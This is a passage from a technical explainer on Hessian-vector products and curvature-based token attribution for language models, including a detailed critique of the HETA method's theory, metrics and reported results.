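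A finite difference of gradients, (∇f(x + rv) − ∇f(x))/r, approximates the Hessian-vector product without special software, but it can be inaccurate. A large step r misses changes in curvature along the step, while a small one, as Pearlmutter explains, subtracts two nearly equal gradients and loses most of their digits. With 32-bit numbers and gradient entries near 1, rounding errors of about 10⁻⁷ become errors in the product of about 0.0001 at r = 10⁻³ and about 0.1 at r = 10⁻⁶. Many language models run in the bfloat16 format, which has only two or three digits of precision, so the difference can be mostly rounding error. In a ReLU network, a step that crosses a hinge gives the jump in the gradient divided by r, so the result depends on r much as a smoothed Hessian depends on the smoothing width.

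Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues (2024), in *How to compute Hessian-vector products?*, timed the exact methods in JAX and PyTorch, the two main frameworks for this work. Dangel, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, measured their own PyTorch library, curvlinops. The table gives time and memory as multiples of those for computing one gradient.

| Method and software | Networks | Time | Memory |
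|---|---|---|---|
| Finite difference, in theory | any | 2 | 1 |
| Exact, JAX with compilation | ResNet34, ViT, BERT | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| Exact, PyTorch 2.1 | ViT, BERT | 4–5 | 3–3.5 |
| Exact, curvlinops | ResNet50, nanoGPT | 4.5–5.5 | 3–4.5 |

The choice of framework mattered more than the choice of method. In compiled JAX, reverse-over-reverse was slightly slower than the other two methods and used the same memory. In PyTorch, forward-over-reverse was slower than reverse-over-reverse on the two transformers, contrary to theory, possibly because PyTorch could not yet compile its forward mode. Those software versions date from 2023, so the gap may have narrowed. *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (2019) cites a theoretical memory limit for reverse mode of twice that of a gradient, but the measured figures exceed it. All these measurements are for Hessian-vector products with respect to weights,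 but products with respect to inputs pass through the same network, so the ratios are probably similar.

Even at this speed, computing the full Hessian is impractical. It requires one Hessian-vector product per column, and 2.1 million products at a third of a second each would take eight days.

### What a few products reveal

For attribution, the most useful single product is the one with the displacement δ from the input to the baseline. If an analyst splits every pair term of the Taylor expansion equally between its two features, the score of feature i simplifies to

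ai = δi · (gi + ½(Hδ)i)

where g is the gradient. One product therefore gives second-order scores for all 2.1 million coordinates. For x1·x2 at (2, 3) with a baseline of zero, δ is (−2, −3), Hδ is (−3, −2), and both scores are −3, as before.

Scores for pairs of tokens take more products, but still a manageable number. When v holds one token's displacement and zeros elsewhere, the Taylor pair term for that token and another is the dot product of the second token's part of Hv with its displacement. One product gives a token's interactions with all 511 others, and 512 products give the complete table. To study a single coordinate, the analyst can use a vector with a one in that position and zeros elsewhere. The product is then the corresponding column of the Hessian, which is also a row because the matrix is symmetric.

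The diagonal is harder to obtain, because each product mixes it with the off-diagonal entries. Hutchinson's estimator separates them by averaging. It draws a vector v whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability, and multiplies each entry of Hv by the matching entry of v. For feature i this gives

vi(Hv)i = Hii + Σj≠i Hij vi vj

The diagonal entry survives because vi² is always 1. The products vi·vj are positive as often as negative, so the remaining terms average to zero. Adding up the results over all features gives vᵀHv, whose average is the trace, the sum of the diagonal. The matrix of x1·x2 shows why a single draw isn't enough:

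| v | Hv | Estimate of the diagonal | Estimate of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | −2 |
| (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | −2 |
| (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Average | | (0, 0) | 0 |

The true diagonal is zero, but each draw gives +1 or −1. The average of 100 independent draws typically differs from zero by 0.1, and using four times as many draws halves this typical error. Taking absolute values before averaging gives 1 regardless of the number of draws.

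The noise in a diagonal estimate comes entirely from interactions. Its standard deviation for one draw is the square root of the sum of squared off-diagonal entries in the row. In the 512-token example, if every off-diagonal entry in a row were a thousandth of the diagonal entry, a single draw would still have a standard deviation of 1.4 times the diagonal entry, because the row has so many entries. Pearlmutter expected the diagonal to become less dominant as networks grow, which would make this problem worse.

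Variance-reduced estimators help when a few eigenvalues dominate. Dangel and colleagues implement two for the trace, Hutch++ and XTrace, and one for the diagonal, XDiag. These estimators need more memory than plain averaging.

A Hessian can be large even when its trace is small. For example, the Hessian of x1·x2 has a trace of zero, but the function has strong curvature. The same random products can be used to estimate the Hessian's overall size. *Curvature Propagation Appendix* shows that the average of ‖Hv‖² equals the sum of all squared entries of H. For x1·x2, every draw gives the correct value of 2.

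### Finding the leading eigenvectors

The eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in magnitude are the directions in which the gradient changes fastest. The simplest way to find them is the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by H until its direction settles. For x1·x2, a vector that starts at (1, 0) never settles. It alternates between (0, 1) and (1, 0) because the two eigenvalues, 1 and −1, are equal in magnitude.

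Lanczos's algorithm avoids this by keeping the earlier vectors:

1. Choose a random vector of length 1 and multiply it by H.
2. Subtract from the result its components along the vectors found so far, and rescale the remainder to length 1. This is the next vector to multiply.
3. After k products, collect the dot products and lengths from these steps in a k × k matrix. Its largest and smallest eigenvalues approximate those of H, and its eigenvectors show how to combine the k vectors into approximate eigenvectors of H.

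For the function x1·x2, two Hessian-vector products are enough to recover both eigenvalues and their eigenvectors, which are (1, 1), where the two features change together, and (1, −1), where they change in opposite directions.

Lanczos steps must run in sequence. Randomised methods, such as the randomised singular value decomposition (SVD), instead multiply H by a batch of random vectors at once. The resulting vectors lie mostly along the leading eigenvectors, so the method searches for eigenvectors only among combinations of these vectors, which is a small problem. Dangel and colleagues point out that finding k eigenvectors this way takes a number of parallel products proportional to k, whereas an iterative solver needs that many in each of its sequential rounds. The approximation is good if the other eigenvalues are small. The limit on the rank of a ReLU classifier's loss Hessian guarantees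 this when there are few classes, but the analyst has to check it for other outputs.

### Cheaper approximations and what they discard

Multiplying the Gauss–Newton matrix by a vector v never requires differentiating a gradient. A forward-mode pass computes Jv, the change in the logits. This is multiplied by a small matrix for the softmax or loss, and an ordinary backward pass then multiplies the result by Jᵀ. Dangel and colleagues found that these products were faster and used less memory than exact Hessian-vector products, though not by the factor of about two that an earlier study had reported. They omit the network's own curvature, which in a transformer includes the interactions that attention creates.

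*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* multiplies the Hessian by a vector with random signs at one token's coordinates and zeros elsewhere, keeps the entries of the product that belong to that token, and sums their absolute values. It averages this sum over several draws and repeats the process for every token. With 512 tokens, the blocks it uses hold 0.2% of the Hessian's entries and exclude every interaction between different tokens. If x1 and x2 were two tokens with one coordinate each, both would score zero. Ignoring these interactions doesn't reduce the number of products, because the method still needs at least one per token, and each product already contains that token's effect on all the other tokens' gradients. Because HETA takes absolute values before averaging, the score measures the size of a block, not its diagonal or its sign.

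**Low rank.** Keeping 64 eigenvectors of the 512-token Hessian takes about half a gigabyte instead of 17.6 terabytes, but loses information. For x1·x2, the best rank-one approximation of the Hessian has ½ in every entry (or the same with −½ on the diagonal). It halves the interaction and adds curvature for each feature alone that the function doesn't have. *HETA* bounds the error in a token's score by √d times the size of the discarded part, where d is the number of coordinates per token. But the score in that bound sums the absolute values of d × Td entries, where T is the number of tokens, and this sum can exceed the square root of the summed squares by a factor of d√T. For the 512-token prompt, that factor is about 93,000, while √d is only 64, so the bound offers little assurance.

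**Selected layers.** Another variant of HETA computes curvature only in the last six layers, so it omits all interactions that earlier layers create. A high score for a position is also weaker evidence about the original word at that position, as with the late-layer CLIP scores.

The variant that needs the least computation replaces the curvature term with the squared gradient. This requires no second derivatives, but the squared gradient is zero wherever the gradient is zero, and those are the points where the Hessian was supposed to add information.

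On 1,000 texts of 512 tokens, HETA had an AOPC of 0.61 with full curvature, 0.59 at rank 64 (with about a quarter less running time), 0.57 with six layers and 0.52 with squared gradients. HETA's score also includes an attention term and a masking term that don't depend on the Hessian, so the curvature scores themselves changed more than these differences suggest.

**Screening by the gradient.** *From Graphs to Gradients* (Evangelatos, Diou and colleagues, 2026) ranks variables by first-order scores and computes second derivatives only for the top k and their neighbours. Its model is an energy function for the sensors and actuators of an industrial water-treatment testbed, not a neural network. Each variable interacts with only a few others, so most of the Hessian is zero by design and the second-order step takes little computation. In a neural network, this screening could remove the features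 whose effects are clearest in the Hessian, such as both inputs of x1·x2 at the origin, where the gradient is zero. Screening with one Hessian-vector product Hδ, where δ is a meaningful displacement, is safer. For a move from the origin to (2, 3), Hδ is (3, 2), so both features get nonzero scores.

### Fused attention kernels

Attention compares every token with every other, so a text of N tokens produces an N × N matrix in each attention head. Fused kernels such as FlashAttention process this matrix in small tiles without storing it whole. Programmers write the backward pass of these kernels by hand, and automatic differentiation cannot compute second derivatives through them unless someone also writes the derivative of the backward pass. In *2nd derivative for attn is not working*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user reports that a transformer's second derivatives worked in version 1.13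 but failed in version 2.1.

In September 2026, PyTorch's standard attention function still had no accelerated version that supported a second backward pass, according to *FlashBoB* (Givans, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026). An analyst who wants exact products has to switch to the plain version, which stores the full N × N matrices. For short prompts this is only an inconvenience. The paper tested one attention layer of the size used in GPT-2 Small, with a batch of four texts. At 512 tokens, the second backward pass took 5 milliseconds with plain attention and 1.3 with the paper's kernel. At 4,096 tokens, plain attention took 266 milliseconds and used 28 times as much memory as the kernel, which took 26. At 8,192 tokens, plain attention no longer fitted on an 80-gigabyte card. Whole models run out of memory at shorter lengths. A second-order training step for Llama 3.2 1B on a single text of 4,096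 tokens needed 152.5 gibibytes with plain attention and 39.8 with the new kernel.

FlashBoB computes the exact second derivative in two passes over the tiles. One pass holds a block of rows of the attention matrix and runs through the columns, and the other does the reverse. Between passes it stores only two numbers per row and recomputes everything else tile by tile. On ten complete language models it was 1.6 to 3.8 times as fast as the fastest exact alternative. FlashBoB is a separate package and doesn't cover every kind of attention. For models whose query heads share keys and values, for instance, it requires bfloat16 and doesn't support sliding windows.

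In JAX, the availability of second derivatives for attention depends on how the model implements it. JAX's forward and reverse differentiation modes can be nested, so attention written in ordinary JAX operations has second derivatives, and computing them takes as much memory as in PyTorch's plain version. A hand-written fused kernel has only the derivatives that its programmers supplied. An analyst should test the kernel by comparing one Hessian-vector product with a finite difference on a short input in 32-bit precision.

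The HETA experiments reportedly all used PyTorch with fused attention, where this obstacle rules out the exact products that the method describes. The experiments may have used plain attention for the curvature term, or they may have used the Gauss–Newton substitute that the method allows, which would measure something different.

Several approximations, including finite differences and the Stein's-lemma estimator behind SmoothHess, work with fused kernels because they use only ordinary gradients. Ordinary gradients can also estimate the product of a vector v with the Gauss–Newton matrix of the log-probability loss. This method samples the next token from the model's own predictions, computes the gradient g of that token's log-probability, and averages g(gᵀv) over many samples. A fused kernel with a forward mode, which *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) built for FlashAttention, is more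 direct. The kernel computes Jv and the standard backward pass multiplies by Jᵀ, so together they give Gauss–Newton products without storing the attention matrix, though they don't give the full Hessian.

### Curvature libraries and Taylor mode

Libraries now hide most of these details. In curvlinops, the user specifies a model, a loss and some data, and receives an object that can be multiplied like a matrix but stores no entries. The same code can use the exact Hessian, the Gauss–Newton matrix or a Kronecker-factored approximation for weights. The object also works with the numerical library SciPy, which has mature eigenvalue solvers. Dangel and colleagues concede that this convenience makes it easier to use the wrong curvature matrix without noticing.

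The curvlinops library also checks that repeated evaluations agree. Dropout switches off random neurons, so each Hessian-vector product would use a slightly different Hessian, but solvers such as Lanczos's are designed for a fixed one. Curvlinops is built for curvature with respect to weights, so an analyst explaining a prediction would have to pass the input embeddings to it as if they were parameters.

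Taylor mode takes a different approach and dispenses with the backward pass. It replaces the input with x + tv and carries the constant, linear and quadratic coefficients in t through every layer. For x1·x2 at (2, 3) the result is

(2 + t·v1)(3 + t·v2) = 6 + t·(3v1 + 2v2) + t²·v1v2

Twice the last coefficient equals vᵀHv, so with random signs Taylor mode gives the same +2 or −2 as in the table for Hutchinson's estimator. Taylor mode can also isolate the interaction between two features. This takes two evaluations of vᵀHv, the first with +1 for both features and the second with +1 for one and −1 for the other, with all other entries of v set to zero. Subtracting the second result from the first and dividing by four gives the off-diagonal entry of H for that pair. For x1·x2 this is (2 − (−2))/4 = 1, which is correct.

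*Collapsing Taylor Mode Automatic Differentiation* (2025) reduces the computation the method needs when an analyst wants the sum over many directions, as for a trace. The highest coefficient enters each layer's formula linearly, so the software can add up the quadratic coefficients of all directions early and carry one sum through the network instead of a separate value for each. However, Taylor mode returns one number per direction, while a Hessian–vector product returns one per input, so the product takes far less computation for a map over all 2.1 million coordinates of the 512-token prompt.

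## Scoring the input tokens of language models by curvature

A language model writes one token at a time, so explaining its output means finding which earlier tokens led to each new one. Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues proposed a second-order method for this in a 2026 workshop paper, *Can Linear Attributions Explain Nonlinear LLMs?*, and published the full version, *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, at the ICLR conference that year. In their experiments, HETA far outperformed competing methods, though the size of its lead depended heavily on the test, and the Hessian supplies only one of the three terms in its score.

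### The three terms of the score

Let T be the position of the token to explain, the target. HETA gives each earlier token i the score

Attr(i) = Mi · (β·Si + γ·Ii)

where Mi is a gate based on attention, Si measures curvature and Ii measures the effect of masking the token. The weights β and γ are both 0.5 in the main experiments.

The gate uses attention rollout, which follows the attention weights from token i through the layers to position T. It multiplies these weights by the size of the vectors that attention passes on, adds up the results over all layers and heads, and rescales them so that the gates of all tokens sum to 1. Pramanik and colleagues prove that a token with no attention path to the target gets a score of zero. In an ordinary decoder, however, softmax attention gives every earlier token a positive weight. The theorem therefore guarantees a zero score only for tokens after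 the target, which cannot influence it.

The curvature term for token i, Si, is based on the second derivatives of the target's log-probability with respect to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens. A variant of Hutchinson's estimator estimates Si from Hessian–vector products, using vectors of random signs. Si is large if the gradient for token i changes quickly as that token's embedding moves.

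For the masking term, HETA replaces the token's embedding with a neutral one, runs the model again, and compares the two predictions by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

Ii = Σv P(v) · log(P(v) / Pi(v))

Here P(v) is the probability of word v with the full input and Pi(v) is its probability with token i masked. If two words have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 before masking and 0.5 each afterwards, Ii is 0.37. Because the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, a token's score also reflects how masking it changes the odds among words that the model didn't choose.

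All three terms are zero or positive, so a HETA score can't show whether a token made the target more likely or less likely.

The gate can also reverse the ranking that masking alone would give. Suppose masking token A gives a divergence of 2.0, masking token B gives 0.2, and both have zero curvature. If their gates are 0.05 and 0.6, A scores 0.05 and B scores 0.06. Pramanik and colleagues themselves argue that attention is an unreliable sign of influence, but the gate helped in their experiments. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they replaced the internal signals from individual tokens and measured how much the target's log-probability fell. HETA's ranking of the tokens had a correlation of 0.78 with these effects, compared with 0.53 without the gate.

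Curvature and masking have different units, so weighting them equally doesn't give them equal influence. Multiplying every embedding by 10 and dividing by 10 inside the first layer would leave the model's predictions and the masking term Ii unchanged, but would shrink the curvature term Si by a factor of 100. The balance also shifts with the model's confidence. As the probability of the target approaches 1, the curvature of its log-probability approaches zero for every token, but masking a token can still change the prediction a great deal.

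### What the curvature term leaves out

HETA's estimator omits interactions between tokens, but the paper's appendix defines Si as the sum of the absolute values of all entries in the token's rows of the Hessian, including the entries it shares with other tokens. For the function x1·x2, where x1 and x2 are tokens, this definition gives each token a score of 1, while the estimator gives each 0.

The two also disagree within a single token. The estimator adds up the entries of a row with random signs before it takes the absolute value, so some of them cancel. The result roughly tracks the length of each row (the square root of its sum of squares), not the sum of its absolute entries. Suppose a token has four coordinates:

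| The token's 4 × 4 block | Sum of absolute entries | Average of the estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere | 4 | 4 |
| ½ in every entry | 8 | 3 |

The estimator ranks the first token above the second, the reverse of their order under the definition. The appendix's error bounds apply to the sum of absolute entries, so they don't cover the score HETA computes.

Si also does not account for how far the token's embedding is from a masked or neutral one, so it is a sensitivity in the sense of Mamalakis and colleagues, not an attribution. The curvature at a token's embedding can be high even if the token contributed little to the prediction.

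### The theoretical case for curvature

Pramanik and colleagues justify using the Hessian by pointing to inputs where the gradient is zero but the token still matters. Their example is f(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2). At (0, 0), the gradient is zero, but raising x1 to 2.1 increases the output to 0.1. Integrated Gradients also gives zero if its path stays in the flat region. However, the Hessian is also zero at (0, 0), as it is almost everywhere for a ReLU function, so the curvature term misses the influence of x1 too.

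They also mention a smooth version, log(1 + exp(z)) with z far below zero, where the gradient is tiny. The second derivative is just as tiny there, and at z = −10 both are about 0.000045. The Hessian adds information where the gradient passes through zero and the function curves, as at the bottom of a parabola or at the origin of x1·x2. HETA's estimator misses the x1·x2 case when x1 and x2 belong to different tokens.

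The appendix then gives a lower bound on the error of gradient-only explanations. For a displacement Δ, the error is exactly ½|ΔᵀHΔ|, with H evaluated at some point along the displacement. According to the lemma, if every eigenvalue of H has an absolute value of at least μ, the error is at least ½μ‖Δ‖². This is true only if all the eigenvalues have the same sign. The Hessian of x1·x2 has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so μ is 1, and the error for a move of length 2 should be at least 2. But if only x1 changes, the function is linear and the gradient-only explanation has no error. A remark after the proof acknowledges that the error may be small where signs cancel, but the lemma doesn't require the eigenvalues to have the same sign.

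The main theorem is meant to show that HETA's error is smaller than a gradient-only or masking-only method's. It starts from upper bounds on the errors of those two methods and subtracts an amount proportional to β. A large enough β would make this bound negative, but an error can't be negative, so the inequality can't hold as written. Adding a positive curvature score to an attribution also brings its total closer to the true change only when the total was too low. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect better explanations from HETA, and the case for it rests on the experiments.

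### Results on four language models

Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on four models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using three existing datasets. LongRA has distracting sentences between related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo", TellMeWhy contains questions about why characters in short stories acted as they did, and WikiBio provides biographies for the model to continue. The researchers compared HETA with nine other methods, including Integrated Gradients, attention rollout and ReAGent, which replaces tokens with alternatives from a second language model and measures the effect.

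The main measure was Soft-NC, where higher is better. In each cell, HETA's score comes first and the best rival's second:

| Model | LongRA | TellMeWhy | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.1, 2.05 | 9.0, 1.82 | 3.9, 1.85 |
| GPT-J 6B | 10.3, 2.05 | 9.2, 1.89 | 3.8, 1.91 |
| Phi-3 14B | 10.8, 2.15 | 9.5, 1.82 | 4.2, 1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.9, 1.55 | 8.6, 1.28 | 3.7, 1.15 |

HETA's lead is about fivefold or more on the first two datasets and two- to threefold on WikiBio.

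The method's lead was much smaller in an extended comparison that used ordinary deletion and insertion tests on GPT-J and LongRA. This comparison added GiLOT, a 2024 method based on optimal transport.

| Method | AOPC, deletion | AOPC, insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| ReAGent | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| GiLOT | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| HETA | 0.60 | 0.51 |

On the same model and dataset, HETA beats ReAGent by a factor of six on Soft-NC and by 5% on the deletion test. Its lead of 0.01 over GiLOT may be noise, since the paper reports the standard deviation over three runs only as "less than 0.04".

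### Soft-NC and Soft-NS

The two kinds of test differ in how they use the scores. A deletion test uses only the order of the tokens. Soft-NC (normalised soft comprehensiveness) and Soft-NS (normalised soft sufficiency) treat each score as a probability. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, describe the procedure for scores si between 0 and 1:

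1. For Soft-NC, set each token's embedding to zero with probability si, so that important tokens usually disappear. For Soft-NS, keep each embedding with probability si, so that important tokens usually stay.
2. Run the model and measure how far its next-token distribution has moved from the original. The measure is the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.
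3. Measure the same distance, D0, with every embedding set to zero.
4. With D for the distance in step 2, Soft-NC is D/D0 and Soft-NS is max(0, D0 − D)/D0.

Random removal is meant to produce less unnatural inputs than deleting whole groups of tokens at once. But Huang and Chan point out that the number of tokens removed or kept depends on the average score. For example, one method might score three tokens 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and another might score them 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The order and proportions are the same, but the second method removes 1.4 tokens on average instead of 0.7, so it will usually get a higher Soft-NC.

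This effect can be larger than the differences between methods. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and had a Soft-NS of 0.132, while Integrated Gradients kept 18 words and had a Soft-NS of 0.089. Random scores beat all six established methods in that comparison, and only Huang and Chan's method, which kept 62 words, did better.

Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a fixed target. They repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. With this correction, random scores came last on Soft-NS for both models they tested, as they should. The differences between methods were modest. Averaged over five datasets, the best method beat random scores by 18% on one model and 28% on the other for Soft-NS, and by 18% and 4% for Soft-NC.

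Huang and Chan did not test HETA, so its position under the corrected measures is unknown. Its curvature term has no upper limit, so the scores need rescaling before they can serve as probabilities, and the choice of scale affects how many tokens the test removes. Pramanik and colleagues don't describe this step. HETA's lead is fivefold on Soft-NC but 5% in a deletion test, as one would expect if its scores were simply larger on average, although the published figures can't confirm that.

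The figures also don't fit Huang and Chan's formulas. Soft-NS must lie between 0 and 1, but HETA's values are between 2.0 and 2.6, and several competing methods have negative values. Soft-NC can't be negative either, yet attention rollout has a Soft-NC of −1.48 on all three datasets with Llama. Pramanik and colleagues must have used a different version or scale of these measures, but they don't give its formula.

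### What the Hessian contributes

Comparisons between HETA and other methods can't isolate the effect of the Hessian, because HETA also has the gate and the masking term. The best evidence is an ablation that removes one term at a time, with results averaged over the four models. Counterfactual AOPC is a deletion test in which a plausible wrong answer replaces the correct one in the text. Pass@5 is the share of texts for which, after an intervention in the model's middle layers, the top five tokens include part of the known evidence. Span F1 measures agreement with labelled evidence.

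| Version | Counterfactual AOPC | Pass@5 | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HETA | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Without the Hessian | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Without masking | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Without the gate | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| ReAGent, the best rival | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

The Hessian term helps, since removing it lowers the score from 0.63 to 0.53, which is more than the reported variation between runs. But removing it hurts performance less than removing any other term, on every measure. The gate and the masking term alone account for about half of the lead over ReAGent.

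Replacing the second derivatives in HETA with squared gradients, as described earlier, lowered AOPC from 0.61 to 0.52 and cut the time for 1,000 texts from 455 seconds to 240. The drop in AOPC suggests that curvature holds information that the size of the gradient lacks. But squared gradients are on a different scale from Si, and the paper reports no new search for the best weights after the swap, so part of the drop may come from a poor balance with the masking term.

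Pramanik and colleagues did vary the weights for the original score:

| Weight of Hessian, masking | 0, 1 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 | 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness error | 0.179 | 0.143 | 0.108 | 0.124 | 0.254 |
| Change under noise | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.025 | 0.041 | 0.087 |
| Agreement between active and passive | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

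The first two measures are better when low and the last two when high. The Hessian alone is worst on all four. Adding small noise to the embeddings changes its scores about four times as much as the masking scores, and its ranking of the words changes most when a sentence switches from active to passive. Noise in the random-sign estimator may contribute to this, but the paper doesn't give the number of draws. On this evidence, curvature is a useful supplement to masking but a poor explanation by itself.

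### Long texts

For texts of 2,048 tokens, HETA can divide the input into windows of 512 tokens that overlap by half. Pramanik and colleagues compared this with two other ways of saving time, a rank-64 approximation of the Hessian and curvature from only the top six layers. These are their results for GPT-J:

| Version | AOPC | Seconds per 1,000 texts | Relative memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.60 | 1,280 | 1.00 |
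| Rank 64 | 0.58 | 850 | 0.78 |
| Six layers | 0.55 | 760 | 0.75 |
| Windows | 0.56 | 690 | 0.72 |
| Rank 64 and windows | 0.59 | 610 | 0.66 |

They recommend the last version for long texts and use it by default in their other experiments. Oddly, the two approximations together come closer to the full method than either does alone. The differences are small, and another of their tables lists an AOPC of 0.55 for the same combination at this length.

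The windows also affect the gates, which in the published algorithm sum to 1 within each window instead of over the whole text. A text of 2,048 tokens has seven windows. A window with nothing relevant to the target receives the same total gate weight as the one that contains the answer, so only the other two terms can distinguish them. This matters most in long texts. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025) found that seven popular methods all gave weight to irrelevant context, and that the error grew with the length of the input.

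### Numbers that don't fit their definitions

Pramanik and colleagues built their own test for irrelevant context. Each of its 2,000 texts combines part of a story with a science passage and ends with a question that only the passage answers. GPT-4o and GPT-5 each marked the tokens needed for the answer, and the tokens marked by both became the labels. Human experts checked 200 texts and found the labels about 93% precise. The Dependent Sentence Attribution score (DSA) is the share of attribution on the labeled tokens minus the share on the story. If a method puts 60% on the labeled tokens, 10% on the story and 30% elsewhere, its DSA is 0.5.

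The shares sum to 1, so DSA can't exceed 1. But the published DSA scores are between 4.25 and 5.10 for HETA and between 2.05 and 3.78 for four rival methods. An earlier anonymous manuscript of *Can Linear Attributions Explain Nonlinear LLMs?* has the same definition and the same scores, and neither version explains why the scores exceed 1. Multiplying every score by the same constant would leave the ranking intact, but the paper doesn't mention such a factor.

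The DSA ablation has a further problem that rescaling can't fix. The paper reports a DSA of 2.97 for the Hessian alone, 2.74 for masking alone, 1.68 for the two together without the gate, and 4.70 for full HETA. Adding two sets of scores and rescaling the total to 1 gives a weighted average of the two rescaled sets, so for any one text, the DSA of the combination must lie between the DSAs of its parts. This makes 1.68 too low if the single-term versions had no gate, as the paper describes them, and 4.70 too high if they kept it. Averages over many texts could fall outside the range only if the combination consistently gave more weight to whichever term had the worse DSA on each text in the first case, or the better DSA in the second.

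The same ablation includes a version with no gate and one with an equal gate for every token. These differ only by a constant factor, so they should rank the tokens identically. Yet the paper reports active–passive agreement of 0.68 for one and 0.61 for the other.

The reported running times are hard to reconcile with the method described. The paper gives 455, 330 and 305 seconds for the full, rank-64 and layer-sampled versions on 1,000 texts of 512 tokens, and exactly the same times and AOPC values for 1,024 tokens. Doubling the length should roughly quadruple the time, because there are twice as many tokens to score and each forward pass takes twice as long. Even the times for 512 tokens seem too short. Masking each token in turn takes 512 forward passes per text. With GPT-J, each pass needs about 6 trillion operations, and the A100 graphics card used in the experiments can do at most 312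 trillion per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The masking term alone should take about 10 seconds per text, or half that if the software reuses the computations before the masked token, but the reported time for all three terms is less than half a second. Unless most texts were much shorter than stated, the experiments probably scored only some of the tokens or used a shortcut that the paper doesn't describe.

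The memory use reported for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, is also puzzling. Its weights need about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, but the paper reports running it on one 80-gigabyte card, with a peak of 49.7 gigabytes for the least demanding version. This requires compressing the weights or keeping some of them off the card, and the paper mentions neither.

None of this shows that HETA's rankings are wrong, but the exact size of its advantages is uncertain. No independent group appears to have replicated the results.

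### Signed corrections for parts of a model

*HEART-VIT* also uses second derivatives, but to decide which image tokens a vision transformer can skip. SPEX and ProxySPEX look for interacting tokens by masking instead of differentiating. The closest counterpart to HETA, *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), explains the model's internal parts. It studies activation patching, which replaces the activation a of one part, such as an attention head, with its value a + δ from a different input and records the change in the output M. Patching every part is slow, so researchers often estimate the change from the gradient. Zhang and Wang add the second-order Taylor term, ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian of M with respect to a.

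Unlike HETA's curvature term, this correction is signed and uses the actual displacement. Computing it takes one Hessian–vector product. If δ is large, the correction can overshoot, so a second version divides δ into several steps and corrects each one. One can also check the method's estimate by carrying out the patch and measuring the change.

The table shows the average error for the five parts with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the names task, the model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name.

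| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps | Integrated Gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

A single correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task, so curvature helps to predict the effect of a patch. In the exception, Pythia on names, the error more than doubled, which shows the danger of extrapolating from one point. Corrections in several steps worked better than a single correction, but so did Integrated Gradients. With equal compute, the two methods tied in seven of nine comparisons, and the Hessian correction did better in the other two. Zhang and Wang call Integrated Gradients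 infeasible for models with 8 billion parameters or more, but by their own count its ten steps take ten backward passes, the same as the five-step correction they ran on those models.

The factual tasks are harder to interpret because both methods level off at almost the same error, about 40% on Gemma, and agree just as closely on the other factual tasks where both were run. With enough steps, both should converge to the true effect, since adding up the gradient along the whole path gives exactly the change in output. The remaining error probably has a cause other than curvature, such as a mismatch between the patch the researchers measured and the one the gradients correspond to.

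Zhang and Wang also use the Hessian to identify where the gradient may be unreliable. They divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate, and flag a part when this ratio is large. On Pythia 410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the parts. This caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. On GPT-2, correcting only the flagged parts achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation.

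The same second-order estimate could score input tokens, with δ as the displacement from a token's embedding to a masked one. Like HETA, it would treat each token separately and omit the joint effect of masking two tokens. Splitting each pair term equally between the two tokens, as in the Taylor scores described earlier, would include those effects and require only one Hessian–vector product for the whole text instead of at least one per token. HETA's experiments don't include either of these simpler scores, so they don't show whether its more elaborate use of the Hessian improves on them.

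## Finding interacting groups: second derivatives against masking

For two features, the synergy described earlier measures their interaction without any derivatives. It takes four runs of the network, with absent features at their baseline values:

D = f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

D, the second difference, is the masking counterpart of an off-diagonal Hessian entry. Some methods use second derivatives to find interacting groups and others use masking, and the two approaches can identify different groups.

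### The second difference as an integral of the Hessian

For a smooth function, integrating twice connects the two quantities:

1. Keep x2 at its input value and move x1 from its baseline x1′ to its input value. The output changes by f(x1, x2) − f(x1′, x2), which is the integral of the slope ∂f/∂x1 along the way.
2. Do the same with x2 at its baseline x2′. The output changes by f(x1, x2′) − f(x1′, x2′).
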